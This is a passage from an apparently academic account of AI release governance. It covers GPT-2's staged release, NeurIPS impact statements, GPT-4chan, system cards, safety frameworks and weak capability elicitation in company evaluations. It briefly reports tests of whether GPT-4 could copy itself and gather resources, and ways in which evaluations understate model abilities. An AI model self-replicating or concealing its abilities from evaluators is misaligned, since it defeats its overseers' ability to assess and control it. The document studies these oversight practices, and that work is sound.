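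| Grover, University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Released small versions in May, gave the largest to researchers on request, and released it to everyone in September | Strong text generators help to build detectors; by September, similar models were public |
| A GPT-2 replica, Connor Leahy | Announced a release in June, then cancelled it | Developers who want time to consider a model's dangers deserve support |
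| HAIM, AI21 Labs | Released only a 345-million-parameter version in August | Respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue |
| OpenGPT-2, Brown University | Released a 1.5-billion-parameter version in August | Many others could do the same, and the model would help detection |
| CTRL, Salesforce | Released a 1.6-billion-parameter model in September | Others could check the research and study defences; self-restraint by scientists is not an adequate way to govern misuse |

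Rowan Zellers and his colleagues gave the most developed version of the argument that releasing a model helps people defend against its misuse. They trained a model, Grover, to write fake news in a chosen style, then adapted it to recognise such text. The largest Grover detector recognised text from Grover models with 92% accuracy. Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that the biggest danger was not releasing such models, because researchers would then have no answer when an adversary built a better one.

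However, detection research did not clearly require releasing the generator. OpenAI had published a large collection of GPT-2's output in May, and anyone could train a detector on it. The company's own best detector used RoBERTa, which is not designed to write text, and did better than one built on a GPT-2 model of equal size. Middlebury's propaganda mostly evaded Grover's detector. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing generators helped defenders, but pointed out that it also helped people who wanted to misuse the generators.

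The argument from replication had better evidence. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had matched many of GPT-2's results, using about $50,000 of computing power and code adapted from Grover. They concluded that many other people could do the same. But Google had lent the students the computers, so they had not paid the $50,000 themselves, and by publishing the weights they spared everyone else the expense and the work. If others can copy a model, secrecy will probably fail eventually, but a few more months of delay may still have some value.

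Salesforce came closest to writing an impact statement before a release. It consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include many companies and civil society groups, which supplied a list of questions about a model's possible consequences. Salesforce's researchers answered them with the company's ethics team but kept the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the assessment found anything that might have changed the decision to release the model. Their paper said the review drew on norms that incorporate values from across society, but Shevlane learned that only the Partnership's staff, and none of its member organisations, had taken part, and that the staff had not recommended releasing the model.

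The same researchers argued in a companion paper that a model's effects depend on how later users adapt it, so governance should not mainly target its developer. They estimated that training GPT-2 cost $250,000, while further training a comparable Google model for one task cost about $3. A member of OpenAI's policy team drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that few groups can afford the initial training, so a developer that uploads the weights gives up its one opportunity to influence the cheap adaptations that follow.

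Leahy's case is the clearest example of an argument changing a release. In June, Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. OpenAI's staff called him the next day and described the possible misuse in more detail than the company had published. He then took the danger more seriously, but still leaned towards release. Later, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that releasing it would weaken a habit of caution that would matter once models became dangerous. Leahy immediately changed his mind about publishing the model.

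Leahy's model also turned out to be poor. Perplexity, a common measure of language models, is roughly the number of words that remain plausible when a model predicts the next one, so lower is better. On a test called LAMBADA, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's replica 109.47. In his *Addendum* he doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2. He withheld it anyway, because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and because releasing it would undermine his message. He gave up less by withholding a weak model than he would have by withholding a strong one. Still, the order of events is unusually clear: he announced that he would release the model, readers objected, and he cancelled the release, which he could do only because he had announced it in advance.

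### What moved the decisions

OpenAI decided to withhold GPT-2 before publishing any reason for doing so. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled colleagues experimenting with the model and becoming alarmed at how readily it wrote fake news about Brexit or celebrities. Some urged the company not to release it before the US elections of November 2018. Staff also wanted to show that a laboratory could depart from the custom of publishing everything. In January 2019 they read a Google blog post that described generating long, realistic articles as an exciting application. Cameron expected Google to release such a model in the usual way and wanted OpenAI to shape the discussion first. OpenAI's February post mentions misuse and the wish to set an example, but not the concern about Google.

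Developers who followed OpenAI's schedule often did so out of deference. AI21 Labs wrote that people overrated the danger of fake news relative to the benefits of better writing tools, but still held back its larger model. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that releasing a large model would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work the company had borrowed from, and that they expected OpenAI to release its own soon. Zellers thought his detectors were a sufficient defence, but he held back the largest Grover model at first, partly to avoid annoying people who disagreed.

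Other companies withheld models without making an example of it:

- NVIDIA published the code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model called Megatron in August 2019 but not its weights.
- Facebook researchers and a Harvard colleague did not publish a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained for a study of detection. Facebook also kept back the code of Pluribus, its superhuman poker player, because people could have used it to cheat online.
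- Google kept the weights of a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot in January 2020, mentioning safety and bias in a blog post.
- Microsoft left out a small piece of code that its own chatbot needed to produce text, though replacements were easy to find, and did not release the weights of Turing-NLG, a 17-billion-parameter model.

Shevlane could not interview the researchers behind these decisions. His evidence about the motives for NVIDIA and Turing-NLG comes from Cameron, who thought that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity and that Microsoft was concerned about the risks of generated text. Cameron also believed that OpenAI had changed what journalists asked about new models, so companies now had to consider the possibility of hostile coverage. This is plausible, but it comes from an employee of a rival firm describing his own firm's influence. If he is right, OpenAI's publication affected other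 companies' releases mainly through the press, whether or not its arguments convinced them.

Commercial interest could also favour release. Google withheld its own chatbot, but one of its programmes lent computing power to Leahy, and later to the Brown students, to copy GPT-2. Google's cloud staff also helped the Grover and CTRL teams. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the students, told Shevlane that Google gained from research papers that used its chips, since other people would then pay to use them. The programme asked the students to release their model quietly, because Leahy's announcement had attracted too much attention.

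Replication did influence the last step. Zellers's team said it released the largest Grover in September because similar models were available, and Cameron admitted that their spread contributed to OpenAI's decision in November. By then, withholding OpenAI's own weights could no longer keep models of that size from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule after others released larger models so that the field would have a complete staged release to study. At least the final weeks of delay therefore had more to do with setting an example than with preventing misuse.

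Shevlane estimates that the episode delayed public access to a model like the largest GPT-2 by about four to seven months. He attributes much of the cooperation to companies' internal reviews, policy staff and lawyers. University researchers faced fewer such checks and had more reason to publish.

### Publicity, research and precedent

Many researchers thought OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 as a publicity stunt. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who work on language had reacted mostly negatively, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. Packt Hub collected similar reactions from Twitter. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, called the decision a triple win for OpenAI, which had done good work, made it look more important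 by withholding it, and got to talk about saving the world. Anima Anandkumar accused the company of spreading fear and obstructing science.

GPT-2 used familiar methods, but the quality of its text was new, so the complaint that it was nothing special is only partly right. On WikiText-103, a test made from Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 18.3 to 17.48, and one critic joked that this small gain must be what made it dangerous. But on LAMBADA it lowered the record perplexity from 99 to 8.6. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching the output of his own dialogue models in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and being shocked by GPT-2's stories.

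The charge that OpenAI sought publicity is harder to settle. The company briefed journalists in advance and was raising money at the time. Cameron confirmed that staff wanted attention, though for a debate about publishing, and said they had expected a bad reception. Any laboratory that calls its own model dangerous also implies that the model is impressive, so outsiders cannot tell a warning from an advertisement by its wording. They can look at what the laboratory gives up, but OpenAI gave up little by waiting nine months, which is consistent with either motive.

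The objection that OpenAI hindered research is better supported. Only four outside organisations became named partners. Zellers said that OpenAI offered his group a demonstration version of a smaller model, without the weights or control over how it selected words, so they built Grover instead. The Brown students also wanted to study GPT-2 but did not get access. In both cases, restricted access led outsiders to build and eventually publish rival models, which OpenAI had wanted to delay.

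*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board", instead of the developer, choose who gets early access. Outside testers would then have less reason to fear losing their place over an unflattering result. OpenAI had itself chosen the partners whose findings it published in November. Some of those findings were unflattering, so there is no sign that it suppressed such results, but readers had to trust its choice of partners.

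OpenAI replied to its critics that it was setting a precedent. It had called the February decision an experiment and said it was unsure the decision was right, but it expected that the field would eventually need rules for publishing risky work. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company on similar grounds. This reasoning does not depend on GPT-2 being dangerous, and the argument that persuaded Leahy included the concession that it probably was not. But when a precedent is based on a mild danger, people who see the feared harm fail to arrive may ignore the next warning.

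Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team in 2019, reconsidered the GPT-2 decision five years later. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him comparing it to a bet on financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison added that anyone could by then train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. In another passage, quoted in *gpt2 five years on*, Clark prefers policies that are good in any future to ones that depend on a single confident forecast of risk.

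OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. A member of its policy team told Shevlane that the first stage had revealed that CLIP could steer other models to generate pictures, a use that had not been high on the company's list. This is a modest example of a developer learning from a stage something it had missed in its written analysis. Solaiman, lead author on the 2019 report, noted in 2023 that some still recommended the method, and that serious research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or even years.

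OpenAI offered its next language model, GPT-3, through an API from June 2020, and after GPT-2 it did not publish a language model's weights again until gpt-oss in 2025. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and took over 100 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, which put replication beyond most students. OpenAI kept the controls that come with hosting, and also vetted the businesses that built on the model. One employee described this to Shevlane as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2". The API was also OpenAI's first commercial product, so safety and revenue both favoured keeping the weights private. The two need not always coincide. In a 2022 email reproduced in Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favoured releasing an open model partly to discourage rivals.

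EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that Leahy had helped to found, wanted to build an open alternative to GPT-3. In 2021 it released GPT-Neo and then GPT-J, which had six billion parameters. The group argued that much safety research requires direct access to a large model's weights, which few people outside the big companies had, and that well-funded groups had already learned from GPT-3's published results what they could build. Leahy had withheld a much weaker model in 2019 to support a habit of caution. The new releases let researchers examine a large model's internals, which OpenAI's API did not allow, but EleutherAI could not see what others did with the models.

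## Impact statements as a condition of publishing research, 2020 to 2022

The developers who argued over GPT-2 could choose whether to explain a release. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, began requiring everyone who submitted a paper to include a statement on the consequences of their work. Governments had required similar documents for decades, starting with environmental law.

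### Impact statements in government

The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam. The agency describes the expected effects, the harm it cannot avoid and the alternatives to its plan. It publishes a draft, invites comments and responds to them in the final version. If the agency leaves out something important, opponents can sue, and a judge can halt the project until the agency corrects the statement.

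The Act does not require the agency to choose the least harmful option. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the Forest Service could lawfully approve a ski resort in Washington State even if this meant the loss of an entire herd of mule deer, provided the agency had first examined the effects properly.

It is hard to measure whether environmental impact statements change projects, because nobody can observe what an agency would have done without one, so the most useful evidence comes from case studies. The political scientist Serge Taylor studied the Forest Service and the US Army Corps of Engineers for his 1984 book *Making Bureaucracies Think* and found that the statements influenced some decisions. He attributed this largely to the environmental specialists the agencies had hired to write them, and to outside groups that could sue if an agency ignored its specialists. If he was right,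 a similar document without such specialists or the threat of a lawsuit might achieve much less.

Canada adapted the idea to software. A federal department that wants to automate decisions about the public, such as those on visa applications, must first complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four levels, and at the two highest levels a human must make the final decision. Unlike the American statement, the Canadian assessment therefore has consequences that the government fixed in advance. But the department assesses its own system, and the requirement does not cover models that private companies release.

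### The NeurIPS rule of 2020

The NeurIPS rule was partly a response to complaints about papers at the previous year's conference. One of the 2020 organisers told Shevlane that people had objected to several after publication, including one on generating a picture of a speaker's face from a recording of their voice. The organisers also took up a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and other computer scientists, who complained that papers in their field routinely described the work's benefits to society but not its harms, and suggested using peer review to change this.

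NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required every paper to include a statement on the ethics of the research and its possible good and bad effects on society. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. If the work was very theoretical or general, authors could simply write that the discussion was not applicable. NeurIPS also promised not to reject any paper solely because of its impact statement.

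The conference could, however, reject a paper on ethical grounds, whatever its scientific quality. It gave as examples methods or data that reinforce unfair bias or whose main purpose is harm. The review form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) had one question on whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work and another on whether the submission raised ethical concerns. Only the second could send a paper to specialists in ethics. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), the technical reviewers were to score papers on their technical contribution alone, and a flagged paper also needed a positive assessment from the specialists.

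The conference received more than 9,400 full submissions. Its 22 ethics reviewers assessed 13 of them, all of which had strong technical reviews. According to the programme chairs, quoted in the blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021), the conference rejected four papers on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions. Their account does not include the outcome for the other two. Some authors had to rewrite their impact statements to discuss risks and safeguards more clearly. Others had to change the work itself, for instance by removing a problematic data set.

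The ethics review, rather than the impact statement, appears to have caused these outcomes. The rules barred rejection for a poor statement, and reviewers flagged papers under a separate question. A frank statement might have alerted a reviewer to a problem, but the chairs reported no such case. According to Shevlane, a good statement could help a paper that otherwise raised concerns get published. Some of the conditional acceptances required authors to fix the statement. The removal of data sets did narrow what authors could publish, but other people had demanded it.

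An author whose paper failed the ethics review lost a prestigious publication but could still put the paper and any model online. NeurIPS allowed authors to post preprints, which are versions of a paper put online before peer review is complete. It also strongly encouraged them to supply code and data with accepted papers.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had by far the longest statement of any accepted paper, at 4,337 words. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of its authors had worked mainly on these questions. NeurIPS gave the paper a Best Paper award. OpenAI was already offering GPT-3 through its API when the conference announced its decisions in September, so a rejection would not have affected the release.

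### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021), the most complete study of the statements, collected them from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences, and half had 138 words or fewer. In 185 papers, or 10%, the authors effectively declined to write one. Statement length and the share of papers without a real statement both varied widely by subject.

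| Main subject of the paper | Declined to write a statement | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation (methods of finding the best solution) | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

Three quarters of the theorists wrote an impact statement even though the conference had told them they didn't have to. Ashurst and colleagues take this as a sign that most authors were willing to reflect on their work. But it is weak evidence of how much they reflected, since a few cautious sentences were also the safest way to meet the requirement.

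Authors mostly named harms that the field already discussed. Privacy, bias, fairness, robustness and safety were among the most common terms related to society. The word "medical" appeared 238 times in the collection and "surveillance" 79 times, although computer vision, the technology behind much surveillance, was the main subject of 96 papers. Ashurst and colleagues also cite another team's close reading of 300 statements, in which bias came up in 24%, reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and effects on labour in 6%.

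Some statements were very general. One mentioned that a method "brings risk" without elaborating. Others covered only the consequences for the paper's technical field, or only those expected within six months. An academic who works on general training methods told Shevlane that colleagues often wrote that a better algorithm might reduce carbon emissions. The academic thought they had not weighed costs and benefits, but had seen the point on social media and assumed the conference wanted that kind of thing.

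Authors also tended to emphasise benefits. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative". About 60% of statements used a synonym of "strength", while 37% used one of "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues call counting synonyms a crude measure, because an author can describe a benefit, such as a use in health care, without any openly positive word. They suggest that some authors may have confused the rule with the impact sections of grant applications, where applicants are usually rewarded for promising public benefits.

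Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers about writing impact statements. About 37 of them had submitted a paper. Most of those who submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and about five in six wrote it without help from outside the team. More than three quarters believed the conference had not taken the statements into account at all, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge the statements.

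Respondents were divided over the requirement. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another thought the rule "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". 56% thought "broader impact" was the wrong way to frame the requirement, and 92% wanted examples to follow. The survey was small, and people chose whether to answer it, so the exact percentages mean little. But most authors reported spending little time on their statements, which is consistent with the short statements in the larger study.

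Neither study provides evidence that writing a statement led anyone to delay or withhold work. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, had listed four possible benefits: anticipating effects, acting on them, reflecting, and coordinating with others. When Ashurst and colleagues examined the statements, they found evidence only of reflection and coordination. Accepted papers were unlikely to show much action anyway, because a researcher who abandoned a project while drafting the statement would not have submitted a paper.

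One weakness of the statements was that researchers wrote them when they submitted a paper, after the research was done. Funders and ethics boards for research on human subjects review a project before it starts. But an earlier deadline may not be enough. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers applying for a grant had to list the risks of their projects. Very few mentioned environmental effects, and none mentioned future effects on society. Most listed minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt unqualified for the task. The applicants who considered broader risks had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

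### From a section to a checklist

NeurIPS dropped the separate section after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), that year's programme chairs, explained the change in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. Authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they wrote about it. The chairs also wanted authors to consider these issues early, so they put a list of questions in the paper template.

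The checklist covered limitations, code and data as well as potential negative effects on society. Authors could answer "no" to a question without risking rejection for it, and the chairs told reviewers to reward candour about possible harm. NeurIPS (2021) also published ethics guidelines, which asked authors, for example, whether their data contained personal information.

Authors now decided where in the paper to discuss harm, and the discussion counted towards the page limit. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the space for effects on society, but authors could use it for another experiment instead. They could also leave the checklist out of the published version of an accepted paper. Prunkl and colleagues had warned that a separate section might make ethics look like an afterthought, which was a good reason to integrate the discussion. But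 integrating it meant that outsiders could no longer easily find and compare the statements.

The ethics review grew at the same time. In 2021 NeurIPS had 105 ethics reviewers, who assessed flagged papers whether or not the papers were likely to be accepted. The conference reported that most of the problems the reviewers raised were not serious enough to prevent publication. Of the nine papers judged most troubling, the chairs accepted eight after revisions and rejected one.

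Shevlane read the reviews of several papers from 2021. One paper proposed a way to identify people by how they play chess, and implied that similar methods could recognise people from other behaviour, such as their writing. The chairs wanted a fuller discussion of the dangers. The researchers added a section arguing for studying such identification in a harmless setting before anyone developed it for a riskier one, and the chairs accepted the paper. The argument is reasonable, but it differed from the paper's original aim, and the researchers made it only when publication depended on it, so it cannot have been their reason for doing the work.

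Another paper was too optimistic about a method for steering the text that language models write. An ethics reviewer objected that it did not acknowledge how hard it would be to reduce the risks of such systems. The authors copied the reviewer's description of the difficulty into the paper but did not change the method, and the conference accepted the paper.

NeurIPS (2022) described the reviews as a way to inform and educate authors, not to punish or exclude them. Reviewers flagged 474 papers that year and 502 the next, about 4% of submissions each year (NeurIPS, 2023).

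The organisers of NAACL, a language technology conference, were less satisfied with their ethics review in 2021. They rejected one paper and accepted six others after the authors met conditions. Their *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* called ethics review highly valuable but very difficult to do well in that form. The organisers wanted as much of it as possible to happen before authors submit a paper, and concluded that a programme committee was not the best group to check ethical standards.

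### Why a conference is a weak place to govern release

Shevlane gives four reasons why a conference has little power over the spread of dangerous technology. The first is that reviewers judge papers one at a time, while the effects of AI usually come from many papers together. Backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a model's weights in training, became well known through a 1986 paper, but researchers could not appreciate its importance until they had other techniques and far more computing power, so an impact statement written in 1986 could not usefully have covered its later effects. Most NeurIPS papers also add to a general stock of methods, and fewer than a fifth of those at the 2019 conference were classed under "Applications".

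A researcher who defended the requirement on Twitter conceded that the individual paper might be the wrong scale for considering consequences, but worried that most people would never think about them unless the scientific process required it somewhere. This is a sensible defence of impact statements as education. The objection about scale is also somewhat weaker when a paper presents a specific model such as GPT-3, because the developer has a definite product to release or withhold.

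Peer review also discourages candour, because an author who wants a paper accepted has good reason to avoid writing anything a reviewer might dispute. Shevlane describes a paper submitted to ICLR, another large conference, whose authors warned that AI with general human abilities might one day escape human control. A reviewer complained that the statement lacked nuance and asked for the implications of this particular paper. The authors replaced the warning with a sentence saying they could foresee no negative social impact. Several of Shevlane's interviewees also worried that lawyers and publicity staff would check company researchers' statements to prevent headlines about what the company had admitted.

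Prunkl and colleagues acknowledge these pressures and recommend clearer guidance, prizes for good statements, and reviewers with the right expertise. A prize would give academics a reason to be frank, but would probably do little to encourage a company researcher whose employer fears a lawsuit. Some of these researchers had written a guide to impact statements, which NeurIPS recommended to authors. They were therefore sympathetic to the rule, but thought its success was far from guaranteed.

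A conference's strongest sanction is rejection, which is too drastic for regular use. An AI safety researcher told Shevlane that the most dangerous papers are roughly the best ones, because they do the most to advance what AI can do. A conference that acted on this view would have to reject the papers it values most. NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020. In 2021, it rejected one on ethical grounds and almost 7,000 for academic reasons.

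The organisers replied that they had never intended to filter out harmful research. One of them wrote that the main test of a statement was "Have you thought enough about this?" On this view, a low number of rejections is not a failure. Prunkl and colleagues hope that a generation of researchers used to thinking about consequences will choose different projects. That could matter more in the long run than a handful of rejections, but Shevlane did not try to measure it. With their reply, the organisers also conceded his main point, that the rule was not a way to control what researchers release.

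Shevlane's last reason is that authors do not know who will use their work and cannot stop them. When one ethics reviewer feared that doctors might prematurely adopt a method for reconstructing medical scans, the programme chair asked the authors to add a warning against medical use without further study, but nobody who builds on the paper has to follow it.

Reviewers therefore tended to focus on what authors could control. They asked about data protection in a paper on measuring mental workload with a brain-scanning headband, but not about what employers might do with such headbands. When another paper used brain recordings from monkeys to improve computer vision, they asked how the researchers had treated the monkeys. These are proper questions, but they concern how the research was done rather than the effects of releasing its results.

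Ashurst and colleagues caution that nobody can judge the full potential of impact statements from one year in which authors had little guidance or warning. A checklist replaced the statements before anyone could find out whether they would improve with practice.

### Proposals for the release of models

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that had given Salesforce questions about its language model in 2019, published six recommendations on responsible publication in May 2021. It advised researchers to disclose more about the possible consequences of their work, research leaders to review those consequences earlier in a project and commend staff who identify harms, and conferences to consider consequences separately from technical merit. A review in the middle of a project could change what a team builds or releases, which a statement attached to a finished paper seldom can. The recommendations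 were voluntary and left the decision with the organisation doing the research. Shevlane notes that the Partnership's paper listed paradigm-shifting research as potentially riskier, although conferences most want to publish this kind of work.

A year later, four Stanford academics, including Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, proposed a board for models themselves in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*. Liang had been one of the programme chairs who introduced the NeurIPS checklist. The group observed that developers of large models were each setting their own release policy. Meta and EleutherAI favoured broad access, OpenAI offered an API, and Google had published only papers about its largest models. They thought it dangerous to leave such decisions to each developer, because a single careless release could cause great harm and every developer had to learn the same lessons again.

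They divided a release decision into four questions: what to release, to whom, when and how. They favoured a staged release, from trusted colleagues to approved applicants and then the public, and wanted the model to meet a safety standard before each step. The proposed board would operate mainly in the middle of this process, where outside researchers apply for access:

1. The developer announces which models are available and what research it considers most urgent.
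2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages with the purpose of the work, the access needed, and a statement of possible harms and how to limit them.
3. At least three members of the board, including the developer, review the proposal and may negotiate changes.
4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring it.
5. The developer makes the final decision and, if it approves, provides access.

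The design avoids several weaknesses that Shevlane found at conferences. Reviewers would consider a particular model and user before access began, and could recommend limited access instead of a plain yes or no. If a developer overruled the board, others would know. Liang and colleagues expected discussion to sometimes change a developer's mind.

But in this scheme, the researcher who wants to use the model writes the impact statement, which covers the harms of that researcher's project. The developer does not have to write a justification for releasing the model. The proposal also excludes commercial products and depends on developers volunteering to take part. The proposal would have done the most to widen access to models that companies were keeping closed. A developer who had already decided to publish weights for everyone would have no applications for the board to review.

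### The dispute over GPT-4chan

This last problem arose in June 2022, a few weeks after the Stanford proposal, with a model from an individual developer. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had taken GPT-J, EleutherAI's open model, and trained it further on more than three years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and misogynist abuse. He called the result GPT-4chan. He let it post on the board through automated accounts, without telling the people there, and it wrote more than 15,000 messages in a day. He also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face.

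The model's card warned about its offensive output and reported something like a benefit, a better score than GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. Hugging Face initially kept the model available, a decision that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, explained on the model's page had followed much internal debate. He justified it partly by saying that the card and Kilcher's video clearly warned of the model's problems, and that the company had switched off the feature that let visitors try it in a web browser. He also thought that researchers might learn something from a model trained on such data, though he called the experiment on 4chan inappropriate.

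Many researchers were not satisfied. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who studies the safety of medical AI, argued that no ethics board would have approved an experiment on people who had not consented to it. Liang and Rob Reich, another author of the Stanford proposal, organised a public statement condemning the deployment of the bots, which more than 300 people signed. The signatories accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as detecting it, but saw none for letting such a model post on a forum. Kilcher described the bots as a prank and thought they could do little harm on a forum that was already so abusive.

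Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. Objections clearly led to the withdrawal, but the model card played little part in it. Kilcher had already advertised what the model did in his video, so critics did not learn of the danger from the card, and their strongest complaint was about the bots. If anything, the card helped keep the model online at first. Its accurate warning answered the charge that Kilcher was hiding the model's faults, but his critics wanted a good enough reason for what he had done.

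The withdrawal also came after people had downloaded the weights more than 1,000 times, and Hugging Face could not recall those copies. A review board like Stanford's would probably not have prevented the release either, because EleutherAI had published GPT-J for anyone to use and Kilcher did not need to apply for access.

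## How system cards came to argue that a release is safe, 2022 to 2025

Yannic Kilcher described GPT-4chan's faults in its model card, but the format did not require him to explain why releasing the model was acceptable. Between 2022 and 2025, the largest developers began to include such explanations in their cards. They first expanded the cards to cover the safeguards around a model, and later adopted written standards of danger to compare their test results against.

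In April 2022 OpenAI published a document on the risks and limitations of DALL-E 2, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. The company drew on the model card and on the system card, a format Meta was using to explain whole services, such as the ranking of posts on Instagram. The wider scope mattered because people would use DALL-E 2 through a website whose filters and content rules made it safer than the model alone. OpenAI described these safeguards and the faults that remained, such as stereotyped pictures of people in certain occupations. It did not say what level of risk would have led it to withhold the model.

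OpenAI published a system card for its language model GPT-4 the day it released the model in March 2023. More than 50 outside experts had tried to make the model behave harmfully, and the company compared the answers of an early version with those of the launched version. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became the separate organisation METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this.

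OpenAI also asked forecasters how to avoid speeding up a race between developers, and one of their suggestions was to wait another six months. The company did not report taking this advice, but it cited the danger of a race as one reason it had spent eight months on safety work before the launch. The card recorded this delay after the fact, and readers still had no standard for judging whether the eight months or the test results were enough.

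### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Developers began to publish such standards in September 2023, in documents called safety frameworks. A framework lists the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what the developer will do if it finds them. Most frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies and found thresholds in nine. Nine also had conditions for halting a release.

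The thresholds for biological weapons show how the wording varies:

| Company | Ability that triggers stronger safeguards | What the company compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon | Nothing stated in the definition |
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | The tools available in 2021 |
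| Google DeepMind | Help for groups with few or moderate resources that adds severe expected harm | A world without generative AI |
| Meta | Help that lets people of low or moderate skill produce known weapons of medium impact | What people could do without the model |

A developer can usually still release a model that has reached a threshold. OpenAI calls the level in the table "High", and it may release a model at that level once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the next level, "Critical", needs safeguards even while the company is developing it. A system card tied to a framework therefore has to conclude either that the model is below the threshold or that it is above and the safeguards are good enough.

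Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers apply their thresholds inconsistently and often leave no margin for test error. If a test might understate a model's ability by ten points, a developer who considers a score of 60 dangerous should act at 50. Developers also tend to judge each danger separately without explaining how they would combine several moderate risks. In aviation, the US regulator sets the limit on how often catastrophic accidents may happen, but AI companies have set their own limits and can change them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, reported that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

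### Three arguments for release

Developers have used three main arguments to conclude from test results that a release is safe. Each argument depends on several premises, and a system card that uses it must support all of them to justify the release.

| Argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | The tests measure the abilities that matter. The testers brought out the model's full ability. The results are below a level that would be dangerous. Nobody can raise the ability much after release. |
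| The model has the capability, but safeguards contain it | The safeguards block almost all dangerous help and are always switched on. Attackers cannot steal the weights. The developer would notice a failure and repair it. |
| The release adds little marginal risk | The same people can already use the models in the comparison. The tests treat all the models fairly. Similar scores mean similar danger. The total risk remains acceptable. |

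A developer can combine these arguments, for example by showing that a hosted model is weak at hacking and that filters restrict access to its knowledge of biology. Safeguards do much less to support a release of open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

### Whether a model really lacks a capability

In a letter to the US government, the research institute MIRI (2024) wrote that before relying on tests, a developer must establish that they measure the model's full ability, that their simplified tasks correspond to the real danger, and that together they cover every way the model could cause unacceptable harm. MIRI thought nobody could yet establish these things rigorously.

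Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. A model may fail a test because it lacks a tool, stops early or puts its answer in the wrong format, and users can often fix such problems. The number of attempts also matters. If each independent attempt has a 15% chance of success, the model has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and one success is enough for an attacker who can recognise a good answer.

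*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) gives several examples of poor elicitation. Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that rates companies' safety practices.

- Meta ran a set of hacking tests on one of its models. When other researchers repeated the tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.
- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research. When it allowed the model several attempts, the score was about 0.72.
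- Anthropic reported 0.21 for one of its Claude models on part of another research test, on which METR had already obtained 0.51 from the same model.

Stein-Perlman admits he picked these examples because they were bad, so they do not show how common the problem is. A higher score also does not always mean that a model is dangerous. He thought Meta's model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, although the tests Meta relied on could not have ruled them out.

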